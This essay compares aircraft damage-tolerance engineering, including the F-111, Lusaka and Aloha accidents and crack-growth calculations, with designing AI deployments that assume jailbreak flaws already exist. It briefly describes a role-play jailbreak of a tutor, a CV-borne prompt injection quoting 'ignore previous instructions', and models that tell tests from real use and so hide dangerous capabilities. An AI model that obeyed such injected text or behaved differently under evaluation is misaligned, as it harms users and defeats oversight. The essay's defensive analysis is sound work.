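# Designing AI deployments on the assumption that jailbreak flaws already exist

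## What it means to design for flaws you have not found

Damage tolerance is the practice of designing a structure on the assumption that it already has cracks, so that people can find and repair them before it fails. Aircraft engineers adopted it in the 1970s. Accidents had taught them that they could not prove a wing was free of flaws, so they asked how long it would stay safe with a flaw in it.

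Developers of AI systems cannot offer that proof either. Bengio, Clare and colleagues report in *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) that several companies released new models in 2025 with extra protections because testing could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Those protections have flaws too. Anthropic concedes in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that making any AI model fully resistant to attempts to get around its protections is probably impossible, and it expects some attempts on its own Claude models to succeed. It therefore makes sense to ask the engineers' question about AI systems, which is what stops an existing flaw from causing a disaster, and for how long. It is much less clear that the engineers' methods also suit AI systems.

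### Three approaches to metal fatigue

Metal under repeated loads develops tiny cracks, which grow with further loads. Engineers call this fatigue and have three approaches to it. Safe life means retiring a part before it is likely to crack. Fail-safe design means the structure can survive the loss of a part for a while without repair. Damage tolerance means assuming a part is cracked from the first day and inspecting it often enough to catch the crack.

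To set a part's safe life, an engineer measures how long it lasts on a test rig and divides that by a scatter factor, because two parts of the same design can last very different times. *Damage Tolerance and Fatigue Evaluation of Structure* (2011), the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance for makers of large aircraft, starts from a factor of three. A strut that lasts 60,000 landings on the rig would then leave service after 20,000, even if it had no cracks.

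A structure can pass its test and still fail in service if the one in service has a flaw that the tested one lacked. *Threats to Aircraft Structural Safety* (Tiffany, Gallagher and Babish, 2010), a history by three US Air Force engineers, reports that the service's 1958 structural safety programme assumed every new structure was free of flaws. The F-5 fighter came through 16,000 hours of simulated flying without a failure, but one F-5 failed after 1,900 hours in service because a tool had left a mark in a highly stressed corner of the lower wing. The test was sound, but the wing it used had no such mark.

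Civil manufacturers turned to fail-safe design after two Comet airliners broke up in 1954. Tiffany and colleagues think no other change did as much for the safety of commercial aircraft, and their survey includes about 40 catastrophes it prevented. But a backup structural member helps only if someone notices that the first member has failed before the backup fails too, and the early fail-safe rules did not require inspections timed to crack growth. Damage tolerance added those inspections. The Air Force wrote detailed requirements for it in 1974, after an F-111 crashed, and the FAA issued the first version of its own guidance in 1978.

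All three approaches remain in use. According to a lecture from TU Delft, the Dutch technical university, a manufacturer's choice among them depends on whether anyone can inspect the part. A part that nobody can inspect gets a safe life. Otherwise damage tolerance applies, which requires either a backup or damage that grows slowly enough to leave ample time to find and repair it. The FAA cites landing gear as a structure that may not suit damage tolerance, so its makers may use a safe life instead.

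### Models, safeguards and the ways around them

A language model is a program that continues text. It takes text from someone, called a prompt, predicts the most likely next token (a word or a piece of one), adds it to the text and repeats. Training on a very large body of writing makes the predictions good. Further training turns the program into an assistant that answers most questions and declines some.

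A safeguard is any measure that keeps a model from giving harmful help. Anthropic uses several on Claude Fable 5, which it released in June 2026. It trains the model to refuse harmful requests, limits who has access, monitors use after the fact, and runs classifiers. A classifier is a smaller AI system that reads requests or answers and blocks those it judges harmful.

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. Suppose a company has trained a homework tutor to give hints but never the finished answer. A pupil asks for the answer and gets a refusal. The pupil then asks for a short play in which a teacher reads the whole solution aloud, and the tutor writes it, including the solution. The second request is for the same solution as the first, but in a form that the refusal training did not cover.

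The weakness that the play exploited is a jailbreak flaw, and the tutor had it before any pupil thought of asking for a play. It corresponds to the crack nobody has found. A narrow jailbreak unlocks one specific behaviour, as the play does if it works only for algebra, while a universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of harmful help. Developers look for both kinds through red teaming, which means making authorised attempts to break a system's safeguards.

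In a jailbreak the user is the attacker, whereas in prompt injection the attacker is usually someone else, who hides instructions in material the model will read, such as a web page or an email, and the model follows them. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, describes a recruiter who uses a model to score job applications. One applicant's CV contains hidden text telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate. The recruiter sees the CV as data and the scoring request as an instruction, but the model receives both as one sequence of tokens and has no internal mechanism that separates them.

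This matters more when the model can take actions. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), written for the US standards institute NIST, defines an AI agent roughly as a program that takes in information from its surroundings and acts on its own toward a goal someone else set. An assistant that reads a person's mail and sends replies is an agent. A hidden instruction in one of those emails could make it send an email, whereas the recruiter's model could only give a bad score.

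### The six parts of the doctrine

Damage tolerance in aircraft engineering has six parts. It helps to keep them separate because an AI system might have counterparts to only some of them.

1. An assumed starting flaw. Unless a manufacturer can show that ordinary maintenance will catch a broken member in time, the FAA wants the calculation to begin with a flaw of the "maximum probable size" that manufacture or service could have left. Nobody has to find this flaw, or even believe that it exists in a particular aircraft. The assumption does need a measure of size, and for a crack that is its length.

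2. A known rate of growth. Engineers work out, and check by test, how long a crack takes to grow from the smallest length an inspector can detect to the critical crack size, the length at which the structure breaks under a load it must be able to carry. Some damage arrives all at once, for instance when a bird or a piece of a broken engine hits the fuselage. There is no growth to calculate in that case. The manufacturer must show instead that what remains of the structure can carry the loads of the rest of that flight, and the FAA sets these lower than the full design loads on the ground that a pilot who knows of the damage will fly gently.

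3. An inspection that can find the flaw in time. The inspection interval, the service allowed between two searches, depends on how fast the crack grows and how well it shows. In AFGROW's *Handbook for Damage Tolerant Design*, which sets out US Air Force guidelines, damage that the crew would notice in the air has an interval of one flight, and damage that a person walking round the aircraft would see has ten flights. A workshop search with X-rays or ultrasound typically comes once in a quarter of the design life. For structure that nobody can inspect, the interval is the whole design life. The inspectors are a source of error as well: Tiffany and colleagues report concern that people who search again and again for rare flaws, and never find one, become complacent.

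4. Redundant load paths. A load path is a route by which force passes through a structure, and a redundant path carries the load if another breaks. What the damaged structure can still carry is its residual strength. Redundancy fails when the paths share a weakness. Neighbouring frames with the same details and the same stresses tend to crack at about the same age, so that when one breaks, the next is in no state to take over. The general name for this is common-cause failure: several supposedly separate protections fail for one shared reason.

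5. A known load spectrum. This is the range of loads a structure will meet in service, with their sizes and frequencies: gusts, turns, landings, braking, each pressurisation of the cabin. The FAA wants it to rest on measurements from aircraft in use, or on a cautious estimate where measurements are lacking. An error here spreads through everything else. The F-4 fighter met harsher loads in service than its makers had simulated in the original fatigue test.

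6. A date of retirement. Cracks too small for normal inspection eventually appear in many places at once, and after that no programme of searches can vouch for the aircraft. So the manufacturer sets a limit, in flights or hours, up to which tests and analysis show that this is unlikely, and the FAA allows no flight beyond it. The full-scale test must normally run for at least twice that limit. Extending the limit takes new evidence, and the FAA explains why it insists on one at all: listing every repair that would keep an aircraft flying indefinitely is "an unbounded problem".

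The parts depend on one another to different degrees. To set an inspection interval, an engineer takes the assumed flaw, applies the load spectrum and counts the flights until the crack reaches its critical size. Without a load spectrum, the engineer cannot calculate how fast the crack grows, and the interval is a guess. Redundancy depends less on this calculation. Manufacturers were building fail-safe aircraft before anyone could calculate crack growth reliably, and they showed by experiment that the structure held. For the Boeing 737 and the DC-8, they drove a blade or a wedge into a fuselage to see whether the crack would stop. An AI developer who cannot do the calculation might still be able to use the parts that do not require it.

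A company that runs a model on its own computers can retire it. Some developers instead release open weights, meaning that they publish the model as files that anyone can run and alter, and they cannot recall those files if flaws are found later.

### Two doubts

The first doubt about applying this approach to AI is that nobody can list an AI system's flaws. An aircraft engineer does not know where the crack is but has a fair idea of where cracks begin, and the FAA names the places: windows, doors, joints, fittings, and anywhere a ground vehicle might bump the skin. No similar list exists for language, and David C warns against filters that block known attack phrases because there are "infinite ways to rephrase an attack". Anthropic similarly says that vulnerabilities in ordinary software are generally easier to find and repair than jailbreaks.

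This doubt is easy to overstate. Aircraft engineers never had a list of cracks, and they too once knew little about where cracks were likely to form. Tiffany and colleagues write that in many early accidents nobody had identified the overstressed spot until the aircraft failed there. But the engineers do have a largest plausible crack size. The doubt is most serious if an AI developer can state neither where the flaws are likely to be nor how bad the worst undiscovered one could be, because the calculation then has no starting point.

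Inspection may also be less reliable for AI models than for aircraft, where a crack looks the same in the workshop as in service. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, which means that dangerous capabilities could go unnoticed before release.

The second doubt is that an adversary chooses the loads. The Air Force aims to keep the chance of structural failure below one in ten million per flight. A statistical target like that makes sense because gusts occur regardless of where the cracks are, and large gusts are rare and seldom hit a badly cracked wing. People who attack an AI system try one prompt after another, keep what works and may pass it on. If ordinary users would stumble on a certain flaw once in ten million conversations, someone with the right prompt could trigger it nearly every time.

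The same objection applies to the redundant load paths. Two frames crack together because they happen to share a design and a history of stress, but an attacker can look for a weakness that two safeguards share and write a single prompt to get through both.

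## Aircraft structures: the F-111, Lusaka and Aloha accidents

Most damage tolerance rules followed an accident, and the first such accident involved an almost new aircraft. On 22 December 1969, a US Air Force F-111 lost its left wing as it pulled up from a practice bombing run in Nevada, and both crew members died. The F-111 was a fighter-bomber whose wings swung back for fast flight. Each wing turned on a large steel pivot fitting, and the left fitting had broken.

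### A flaw in a new wing

Investigators found a flaw measuring 23.4 mm by 5.9 mm in the lower plate of the fitting (Wanhill, Molent and Barter, 2016, *Milestone Case Histories in Aircraft Structural Integrity*). It was a forging lap, a fold that can form when a press or hammer shapes hot metal, and it dated from manufacture. Wanhill and colleagues put the aircraft's flying time at 107 hours, and Tiffany and colleagues put it at 105. In that time fatigue had added only a narrow band of new crack along the edge of the flaw.

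The F-111's wing broke at roughly half its limit load, which is the greatest load that engineers expect a structure to meet in service. The limit was 7.33 times the aircraft's weight. Tiffany and colleagues put the load in the fatal manoeuvre at 4.0 times the weight, and Wanhill and colleagues put it at about 3.5.

As with the F-5, a fatigue test could not have revealed the danger, because the F-111 that was tested did not have this flaw. It eventually reached 40,000 hours in testing, ten times its planned life. The Air Force might have dismissed the crash as an isolated case if it had not seen other structural problems. The F-111 had also shown fatigue and fracture problems during its test programme, and the wings of another new aircraft, the C-5A transport, were cracking early and in many places. The Air Force gave up its safe-life policy and wrote its 1974 damage tolerance requirements.

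How large a flaw should a manufacturer assume? Wanhill and colleagues reproduce the sizes that the 1974 specification laid down. For structure that relies on slow crack growth they include these:

| Assumed flaw | After factory inspection | After a special inspection in service |
|---|---|---|
| Surface flaw | 3.18 mm | 6.35 mm |
| Crack right through the plate | 6.35 mm | 12.7 mm |
| Corner flaw at a fastener hole | 1.27 mm | 6.35 mm beyond the fastener head or nut |

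The assumed flaw is the largest one that inspectors might plausibly have missed. It is bigger after an inspection in service than after one in the factory. In the factory, inspectors can examine a bare part under good conditions, but in service they have to work around fasteners and neighbouring structure, so they may miss larger flaws.

The assumed flaw sizes were a matter of judgement and do not cover every case. The F-111's flaw was larger than the 3.18 mm surface flaw that the new specification assumed after factory inspection. The Air Force relied on factory inspectors to catch flaws that large. If they had missed the same forging lap, a manufacturer could have met the requirement in full and still lost the aircraft.

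The U.S. Air Force's *Revised Damage Tolerance Requirements and Determination of Operational Life Limits* (2011) explains why the service uses assumed cracks. It lists burrs, double-drilled holes, weld defects, scratches, gouges, inclusions, forging laps and other flaws, and calls it "virtually impossible" to specify and model every type and size. So in 1974 the service and an industry committee agreed on a few standard cracks to represent them all.

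The surrogates work because a burr, a scratch and a fold in the metal can all start cracks, and engineers can compare those cracks by length. An AI developer would need a similar common measure for very different jailbreak flaws.

### From an assumed flaw to an inspection interval

Engineers can turn an assumed flaw into a date for an inspection because a crack in metal grows at a rate they can estimate. The usual formula is the Paris law, after the engineer Paul Paris:

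da/dN = C(ΔK)^m, with ΔK = Δσ√(πa)

Here a is half the crack's length and N is the number of load cycles, so da/dN is the growth per cycle. Δσ is the difference between the highest and lowest stress in the surrounding metal during each cycle. ΔK combines Δσ and a to measure how strongly each cycle loads the crack tip. C and m are constants that laboratories measure for each metal. The formula for ΔK applies to a crack in a wide flat plate, the simplest case, and engineers correct it for the shape of real parts.

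This example uses illustrative numbers that describe no particular aircraft. The constants are m = 3 and C = 10^-10, with growth in metres per cycle and ΔK in MPa√m. Each flight loads the plate once, from zero to 100 MPa and back. The metal's toughness, the stress intensity at which the crack suddenly runs through the plate and breaks it, is 33 MPa√m.

The critical size comes first. The plate breaks when 100√(πa) reaches 33, so

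a = (33/100)²/π = 0.035 m, or about 35 mm.

Next comes the number of flights that a crack needs to get there. Rearranging the Paris law and integrating from a starting size a₀ to the critical size a_c gives, for m = 3,

N = [2/(CΔσ³π^1.5)] × (1/√a₀ − 1/√a_c).

If inspectors can detect a 6 mm crack, the first factor is about 3,590 and the second, with sizes in metres, is 12.91 − 5.37 = 7.54. Their product is about 27,000 flights.

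The U.S. Air Force sets the inspection interval at half of this period, or 13,500 flights, so two inspections fall due between the time a crack becomes detectable and the time it becomes critical. The crack is harder to find at the first inspection because it grows slowly while it is short. A crack that starts at 6 mm is only about 12 mm long after 13,500 flights, but it grows the remaining 23 mm to its critical length in the next 13,500.

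Much of the crack's life also passes before anyone can find it. By the same formula, a crack that starts at 1.27 mm takes about 54,000 flights to reach 6 mm, twice as long as it takes to grow from there to its critical size.

The interval is very sensitive to some of the inputs and less so to others:

| Change to the example | Critical size | Flights from detectable to critical | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
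| None | 35 mm | 27,000 | 13,500 |
| Stress of 120 MPa instead of 100 | 24 mm | 13,400 | 6,700 |
| Inspectors can detect 3 mm instead of 6 | 35 mm | 46,300 | 23,100 |
| Toughness doubled to 66 MPa√m | 139 mm | 36,700 | 18,400 |

The second row matters most. If the real stress is 20 per cent higher than the engineers believed, the crack grows faster and becomes critical sooner, and the life falls to about 13,400 flights. That uses up the entire safety factor of two, so an airline that still inspects every 13,500 flights could make its first inspection after the plate has broken.

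Errors of that kind happen. In 2007 an F-15C fighter broke up in flight after a crack ran through a longeron, one of the long members of the fuselage. The manufacturer had machined the longeron too thin, and the load spectrum in the original fatigue test had been too mild by a factor of ten or more. Tiffany and colleagues argue that the method would have worked even with the defective part, because with an accurate stress analysis and up-to-date loads, the Air Force would have inspected that aircraft at least twice before the accident.

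The example also simplifies by using 100 MPa for both the crack's growth and the final break. In practice, engineers calculate crack growth from everyday loads but critical size at limit load, because a cracked wing must also survive the worst gust or turn. Using limit load makes the critical size smaller and the interval shorter. The U.S. Air Force requires special approval of the strength requirement if an aircraft is likely to exceed limit load more than once in ten million flights.

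### What inspectors can find

The example assumes that inspections miss every crack shorter than 6 mm and find every longer one. Real inspections have no such sharp boundary, so engineers describe them by the probability of detection, the chance that an inspection finds a crack of a given size. This probability rises with crack size and also depends on the method, the part and the inspector. Researchers measure it by having inspectors search specimens with known cracks and counting the misses. The *USAF Damage Tolerant Design Handbook* (Miedlar, Berens and colleagues, 2002) gives separate guidance on how to design such trials and how many specimens they need.

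If two independent inspections each have a 90 per cent chance of finding a crack, both will miss it one time in a hundred. But inspections may well not be independent. If a fastener head hides the crack, a second inspector looking from outside will miss it for the same reason as the first.

This happened on the KC-135, an Air Force tanker related to the Boeing 707. To save weight, Boeing and the Air Force had chosen an aluminium alloy for the lower wing that later proved much less tough. Tiffany and colleagues count 28 incidents between 1966 and 1977 in which cracks in those wings suddenly spread. In one, the crack had reached its critical size while still under the fastener head. Even with instruments, the smallest crack inspectors could detect was nearly as large as the critical one, so the calculation gave inspection intervals too short to be practical for thousands of holes per aircraft.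 None of the 28 incidents destroyed an aircraft, because the wing was fail-safe and the neighbouring panels held.

The F-5 and its trainer version, the T-38, had no such backup. In the wing failure that began at a tool mark, the critical crack was only about 5 mm long. The Air Force then developed damage tolerance inspections for the type, but more wings failed in the mid-1970s. It eventually solved the problem by redesigning the wing with lower stresses and a tougher alloy. Inspection is of little use when a crack becomes dangerous at about the same size as it becomes visible. The structure then has to tolerate larger cracks or have a second load path.

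### The proof test

The F-111 fleet had the same problem, because its steel was strong but not very tough and much of it was hard to inspect. The Air Force therefore took each aircraft out of service at intervals for a proof test, which meant cooling the whole aircraft to about −40 °C and loading it heavily on the ground. According to Wanhill and colleagues, inspectors also used the standard methods to check the places they could reach.

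A proof test finds cracks without anyone having to see them. If the structure holds, any crack in it is smaller than the critical size at the test load. The critical size is larger at the lower loads of service, so any remaining crack must grow before the structure fails. In the plate from the example, a test at 150 MPa would break any plate with a crack of more than about 15 mm. A plate that passes has at least 9,600 flights at 100 MPa left before a crack could reach 35 mm.

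The cold makes the test stricter because this kind of steel is more brittle at low temperatures. If cooling lowered the toughness of the plate from 33 to 25 MPa√m, the largest crack that could survive the test would be about 9 mm, and the guaranteed life would rise to about 18,900 flights. These figures are also illustrative.

All of this depends on service loads staying below the test load. An aircraft that has held at 150 MPa in the cold will hold at 100 MPa in the warm, and the pilot, the weather and the flight manual keep the stress near 100 MPa. Red teaming an AI model would support a similar conclusion only if later attackers used less effort or skill than the red team did.

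### Lusaka: a backup that did not hold

The 1974 requirements applied to military aircraft. Civil manufacturers already used fail-safe design and had good reason to trust it. On 14 May 1977 a Boeing 707 freighter operated by the British airline Dan-Air was approaching Lusaka, Zambia, in good weather when its right horizontal stabiliser came off. The stabilisers, the small wings at the tail, push down to keep the nose up. The aircraft dived into the ground from about 800 feet, killing all six people aboard.

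Wilkinson (1979), in *Aircraft Accident Report No. 9/78*, traced the break to the stabiliser's rear spar, the beam that carries most of its load. The spar had metal strips called chords along its top and bottom edges, with a thin web between them. A crack started at the eleventh fastener hole in the top chord and grew for about 7,200 flights until the chord broke. The aircraft made all but about 450 of those flights while it was still registered in the United States.

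Boeing designed this version of the 707 to tolerate a break in the top chord of the stabiliser's spar, adding a third chord halfway down the spar to take over the load. The third chord lay where the spar neither stretches nor shortens as it bends, and its end pin fitted slightly loosely, so it carried no load in normal service and did not wear out. Wilkinson calls this evidence of a responsible approach by the manufacturer. Yet the stabiliser came off within about 100 flights of the top chord's failure.

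Boeing's engineers had assumed that once the top chord broke, the load would pass down into the middle chord and along it to the fuselage. They ignored the stump of the top chord between the break and the fuselage. But the stump was still attached and very stiff, while the loose pin that had protected the middle chord from fatigue also made it less stiff. A large part of the load therefore went down into the middle chord, round the break and back up into the stump, which carried about 30 per cent of the total bending load. On its way up, the load pulled the top edge of the middle chord sideways, across the grain, the direction in which the metal is weaker. That edge tore away, the tear turned down through the middle chord, and the whole spar gave way.

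Boeing later confirmed the explanation in tests on real stabilisers. Its engineers cut through a top chord and loaded the structure in steps. The spar broke in a very similar way to the one at Lusaka, at a load about 35 per cent above that of a steady approach. A pilot raising the nose during that approach could have added more than the extra 35 per cent.

Nobody had done this test before the accident. Boeing had tested the stabiliser of the earlier 707, which had only two chords, by breaking a special pin under load, and that structure had held. The rules allowed a manufacturer to show fail-safety by analysis alone, and the new stabiliser seemed to be a larger version of the old one. Wilkinson accepts that the two were broadly similar while intact, but finds that they behaved fundamentally differently once the top chord broke. Testing a safeguard's backup in one version of a system is therefore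 weak evidence about a new version, even if the two look alike in normal use.

The crack came from another change. The new stabiliser had twisted too easily in flight tests, so Boeing had given it a stiffer top skin, made partly of stainless steel. The stiffer skin took more load and passed it through the fasteners into the top chord. This made the stabiliser stronger but shortened its fatigue life, and the engineers noticed only the added strength.

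The original fatigue analysis also used the wrong load spectrum. It left out the shaking of the stabilisers when pilots raised the speed brakes after landing, which happened about five times a second and peaked at up to 80 per cent of the highest load on a typical flight. The crack also grew less smoothly than the formula suggests. For much of its life it grew steadily by a millimetre every 125 flights, and then its inner edge jumped about 21 mm in a single flight.

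Inspection might still have saved the aircraft. Boeing recommended checking the rear spar every 1,800 flying hours, with 24 minutes per stabiliser allowed for that and some other items. Inspectors who searched the rest of the fleet after the accident found that a partial crack in the top chord was practically impossible to see unless they already knew where it was. A completely broken chord would have been visible, but the aircraft could make at most about 100 flights after the chord broke, and its last such check was 176 flights before the accident.

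Wilkinson points out that the inspection plan was reasonable if one believed the strength calculation. A backup that could carry the load for a long time would have given inspectors ample time to notice the broken chord. But the calculation turned out to be wrong, so the inspection interval based on it was not justified.

Of 521 aircraft then flying with the same stabiliser, 38 also had cracks in the rear spar. Many had distorted or loosened fasteners near the same spot, and mechanics had replaced some on the Dan-Air aircraft. Loose fasteners are common and seldom serious, so nobody reported them to Boeing as a sign of a larger problem.

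According to *Boeing 707-300*, the FAA's account of the accident, the agency ordered inspections of the top chord every 375 flights and later had operators add a fourth chord. In December 1978 it changed the rules for new civil aircraft, requiring manufacturers for the first time to carry out a damage tolerance evaluation and base inspections on the results. Lusaka was one reason for the change. An AVRO 748 airliner had also crashed in Argentina in 1976 after a fatigue failure, and the industry was already discussing an alternative to fail-safe design.

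Tiffany and colleagues report that the 1978 rule omitted the explicit requirement for fail-safe design by mistake. An FAA advisory group tried to restore it in 1999 but failed. Some manufacturers kept to fail-safe design voluntarily, but the rules now put more weight on inspection than on a second load path, which is a poor trade given the KC-135's record.

### Aloha: many small cracks

The new rule covered new designs. For older airliners, the FAA and the manufacturers drew up extra inspection programmes on the same principles. Nobody can inspect everything, so these programmes left out damage that would be obvious. On the Boeing 737, this included cracks in the thin fuselage skin. Straps bonded to the inside of the skin were supposed to stop a long crack, so that a flap of skin would open and let the pressure out gently. The crew would notice the loss of pressure and land. Several tests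 and the fleet's record seemed to support this, so the programme had no special inspection for cracks in that skin.

On 28 April 1988, an Aloha Airlines 737 was levelling off at 24,000 feet between two Hawaiian islands when about 5.5 metres of the upper fuselage tore away. The rush of air swept a flight attendant out. The pilots landed on Maui with eight of the 94 people still aboard seriously injured. According to *Demonstrating damage tolerance of composite airframes*, a paper in NASA's archive, the design should have limited the damage to less than two frame spacings, or about a metre.

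On early 737s, Boeing joined neighbouring panels of skin by overlapping their edges and fastening them with adhesive and three rows of rivets. The adhesive was meant to carry the load, but it was difficult to apply and in some places never bonded properly. Moisture got in, the metal corroded, and more of the joint separated. The rivets then had to carry the adhesive's load. The recesses for their heads went right through the thin upper skin and left a sharp edge at each hole, where cracks started easily.

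Cracks started at one hole after another along the same row. The FAA's accident account, *Boeing 737-200*, describes how many small cracks, each hard to detect, can join rather suddenly into a long critical one. The crack in the worked example grows gradually from 6 to 35 mm, and inspectors have 27,000 flights to find it. When a dozen short cracks in a row join, they skip most of the sizes in between.

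The straps did not stop the tear because they had also come unstuck. Wanhill and colleagues attribute this to the same moisture and corrosion that had loosened the joint. This was a common-cause failure, since the joint and its defence against a long crack had decayed together.

Operators had reported corrosion in the joints since 1970. By 1987 they had found cracks at several of them, and Boeing recommended inspecting all the joints. The FAA required inspection only of the topmost pair, partly because it judged from its statistics that cracks were most likely there and partly because inspecting the rest would take so much work. The Aloha fuselage failed at a lower joint that Boeing had recommended inspecting but the FAA's requirement did not cover.

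Even the compulsory inspection missed cracks. Investigators found them in one of the two joints that Aloha had supposedly inspected, and concluded that the required instrument would have detected them at the time of the inspection. They could not establish whether the mechanics had used the instrument badly or not at all. On the day of the accident, a passenger noticed a crack in the fuselage as she boarded but told nobody.

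Aloha's schedule allowed about 50% more flights between heavy checks than Boeing's recommendation assumed, even though it allowed fewer flying hours. The airline gave each aircraft a heavy check every 15,000 hours, while Boeing recommended 20,000. Cracks in a pressurised fuselage grow mainly with the number of flights, because each flight inflates the cabin once, and Aloha's flights were very short. The accident aircraft had made 89,680 flights in 35,496 hours, an average of 24 minutes each. The airline accumulated flights at about twice the rate that Boeing had assumed. The FAA acknowledges that its own staff approved Aloha's schedule.

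Aloha also divided the heavy check into 52 packages and did many of them overnight, when everyone knew the aircraft had to fly in the morning. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Aloha Airlines, Flight 243, Boeing 737-200, N73711* names the airline's maintenance programme as the probable cause and criticises the FAA's supervision of it. That verdict is fair, but better mechanics would still have been working from an inspection programme that deliberately left out the skin.

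### A limit on service life

The Aloha aircraft had what engineers call widespread fatigue damage. This means that a structure has cracks in many places at once, and they are so large and close together that it can no longer carry the loads the rules require of a damaged structure. The cracks may be in one part, such as along a row of rivets, or in several neighbouring parts, such as adjacent frames. In both cases the structure is no longer fail-safe, often with no outward sign.

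The KC-135 tanker shows how early this can happen. Its fail-safe wings had survived the sudden cracks only because the panels next to the broken one were sound. Boeing took apart several old wings to see whether neighbouring panels were still sound. In selected areas of a wing that had flown 11,500 hours, its engineers found at least 698 small cracks, most between 0.25 and 0.5 mm long. A group of experts estimated that some aircraft could lose their fail-safety between 8,000 and 9,000 hours. Tiffany and colleagues report that the group wanted flight restrictions on any aircraft above 8,500 hours until it had a new lower wing surface, and that no more wing panels failed after the Air Force made the change.

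*Fatigue Evaluation of Structure* (1998), issued ten years after the Aloha accident, was the FAA's first general response to it. It required manufacturers of new aircraft types to show, with evidence from full-scale fatigue tests, that widespread fatigue damage would not occur within the planned service life. A new type could enter service before its test was complete, provided that no aircraft made more than half as many flights as the test had simulated so far.

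The same rule brought the Air Force's assumed flaw into civil aviation. The FAA had originally proposed that the first inspection of all structure come early enough to catch a crack growing from such a flaw. Manufacturers objected that this would require expensive inspections sooner for little gain in safety, and the FAA exempted fail-safe structure in which ordinary maintenance would catch a failure in time. The industry later asked the FAA to move the requirement into guidance, but the FAA refused because guidance is not binding. It also declined to specify a single flaw size in the rule.

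Some critics doubted the fatigue tests. One said that they had never predicted widespread fatigue damage that later became a problem in a fleet. The FAA disagreed. It called the tests indispensable but incomplete, acknowledging that a test cannot reproduce the construction and history of each aircraft and that even two simulated lifetimes cannot guarantee the result. The agency estimated that testing a 162-seat design would cost $87.5 million.

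The last step was the operating limit, which the U.S. Air Force had thought unnecessary in the 1970s. It expected inspections to keep old aircraft safe indefinitely, and the growing cost of inspecting and repairing them to force their retirement eventually. In a 2011 bulletin, the Air Force explained that this view had assumed that engineers had identified every critical location, that mechanics would carry out every inspection and find every crack in time, and that the workshops would have the money and skilled people to keep up. By then it doubted all of these assumptions, and it warned that poor inspection could endanger aircraft well before widespread fatigue damage set in.

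The FAA's rule on such limits for large civil aircraft took effect in January 2011. *Crackdown on Fatigue* (Werfelman, 2011) reports that it affected 4,198 aircraft on the US register. The default limit for the Airbus A319, for example, is 48,000 flights or 60,000 hours. The FAA considers widespread fatigue damage "certain if the airplane is operated long enough", so only its timing is uncertain for each aircraft type.

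Some operators argued that the rule was unnecessary because Aloha was the last major accident in the United States attributed to such damage, and the damage was only one of several factors in it. The FAA replied with about a dozen later cases. Workers had found some of the cracks while stripping paint or looking into something else, which the agency called fortuitous. Cracks had also caused two C-130A firefighting aircraft to lose their wings in flight and crash, one in 1994 and the other in 2002. The rule's estimated benefits of $4.8 million were only modestly above its costs of $3.6 million, so the case for it depends largely on how seriously one takes the risk of a future accident.

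Engineers usually calculate an inspection interval for a single crack, but cracks that grow near each other can speed each other up, and the interval is then too long. There is still no agreed way to account for this. The FAA asked an industry working group how to handle it in structure that is not prone to widespread fatigue damage. In the Aviation Rulemaking Advisory Committee's *Recommendation Report to FAA* (2023), the group advised against changing the rule. It proposed a definition of crack interaction and a sentence of guidance saying that cracking can involve several sites and "at some point" interaction, and it recommended against publishing examples or approved methods. Several members dissented, mostly because they found the proposal too vague to use.

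## The US bioterrorism risk assessment: when an opponent chooses the attack

Engineers can plan around a load spectrum because strengthening one part of an aircraft does not make gusts strike another. In 2006 the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) applied the same kind of calculation to people who plan attacks. Its Bioterrorism Risk Assessment ranked 28 threats by the deaths each was likely to cause, and the government meant to use the ranking to guide defence spending. DHS also asked the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, to review the method. The Council's 2008 review, *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment: A Call for Change*, advised the government not to base decisions on the assessment until DHS had corrected it.

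### How the assessment worked

DHS used probabilistic risk assessment, a method that engineers developed for nuclear reactors. An analyst draws a tree of the ways an accident could unfold and gives each branch a probability. Suppose a pump fails once in 100 years and its backup fails to start one time in 50. They fail together about once in 5,000 years, and the analyst multiplies that frequency by the harm to get this path's contribution to the total risk.

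*Description and Analysis of the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment of 2006*, a chapter of the National Research Council's review, describes a tree with 17 stages. Five were chances for the government to intercept or detect the attack. The attacker would decide the other 12, such as the type of target. DHS handled them all as it would the pump, by having experts estimate how likely each outcome was, given some of the earlier ones. A computer then drew random values around these estimates to build 500 versions of the tree for each threat. A typical path had a probability of about one in ten billion and ended in tens of thousands of deaths or more.

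Norman Rasmussen, whose name is attached to the 1975 reactor safety study on which later work built, was one of the method's founders, but he said in 1976 that he did not believe it could quantify security risks. *Risk Informed Management of Enterprise Security (RIMES)* (Wyss, 2022), a presentation from the US government laboratory Sandia, quotes the remark and reports his reason, that attacks lack the randomness the statistics require.

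### Why the reviewers objected

The committee's main objection was that DHS had used the probabilities of an attacker's choices as inputs, when the analysis should have produced them. Suppose researchers discover that one of the 28 threats is far more harmful than anyone had thought. Attackers who hear of this will be more interested in it, but every probability in the tree stays the same. Similarly, if the government improves a defence that attackers can see, they may go elsewhere, but the model still assigns the same share of attacks to the place that is now well protected.

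In *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008), Parnell, Borio and three other committee members imagine applying the method to the attacks of 11 September 2001. Experts would have given one small probability to the World Trade Center as the target and another to airliners as the weapon, and multiplying the two would have made the risk look insignificant. The example is a little unfair, because any scenario described in enough detail has a tiny probability, and DHS added up all the scenarios for each threat. The more serious problem is that such a sum gives most weight to the choices that experts consider likely, and an attacker may avoid those choices.

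An example with two entries to a system shows how this leads to a bad decision. In the past, 90 per cent of attacks have gone to entry A, where the protection fails 1 per cent of the time. The other 10 per cent have gone to entry B, where it fails 5 per cent of the time. The risk per attack is

0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.014, or 1.4 per cent.

Entry A contributes 0.9 of those 1.4 percentage points, so a defender who can afford only one repair would choose A. But an attacker who always picks B succeeds 5 per cent of the time, and repairing A changes nothing. If a repaired entry never fails, the possible results are these:

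| Repair | Risk per attack if past habits continue | Risk per attack if the attacker picks the weaker entry |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.4% | 5% |
| Entry A | 0.5% | 5% |
| Entry B | 0.9% | 1% |

A defender who goes by the average risk repairs A and expects a risk of 0.5 per cent. If the attacker can choose the attack, the risk is actually 5 per cent. Repairing B instead leaves a slightly higher average risk but cuts the worst case to 1 per cent.

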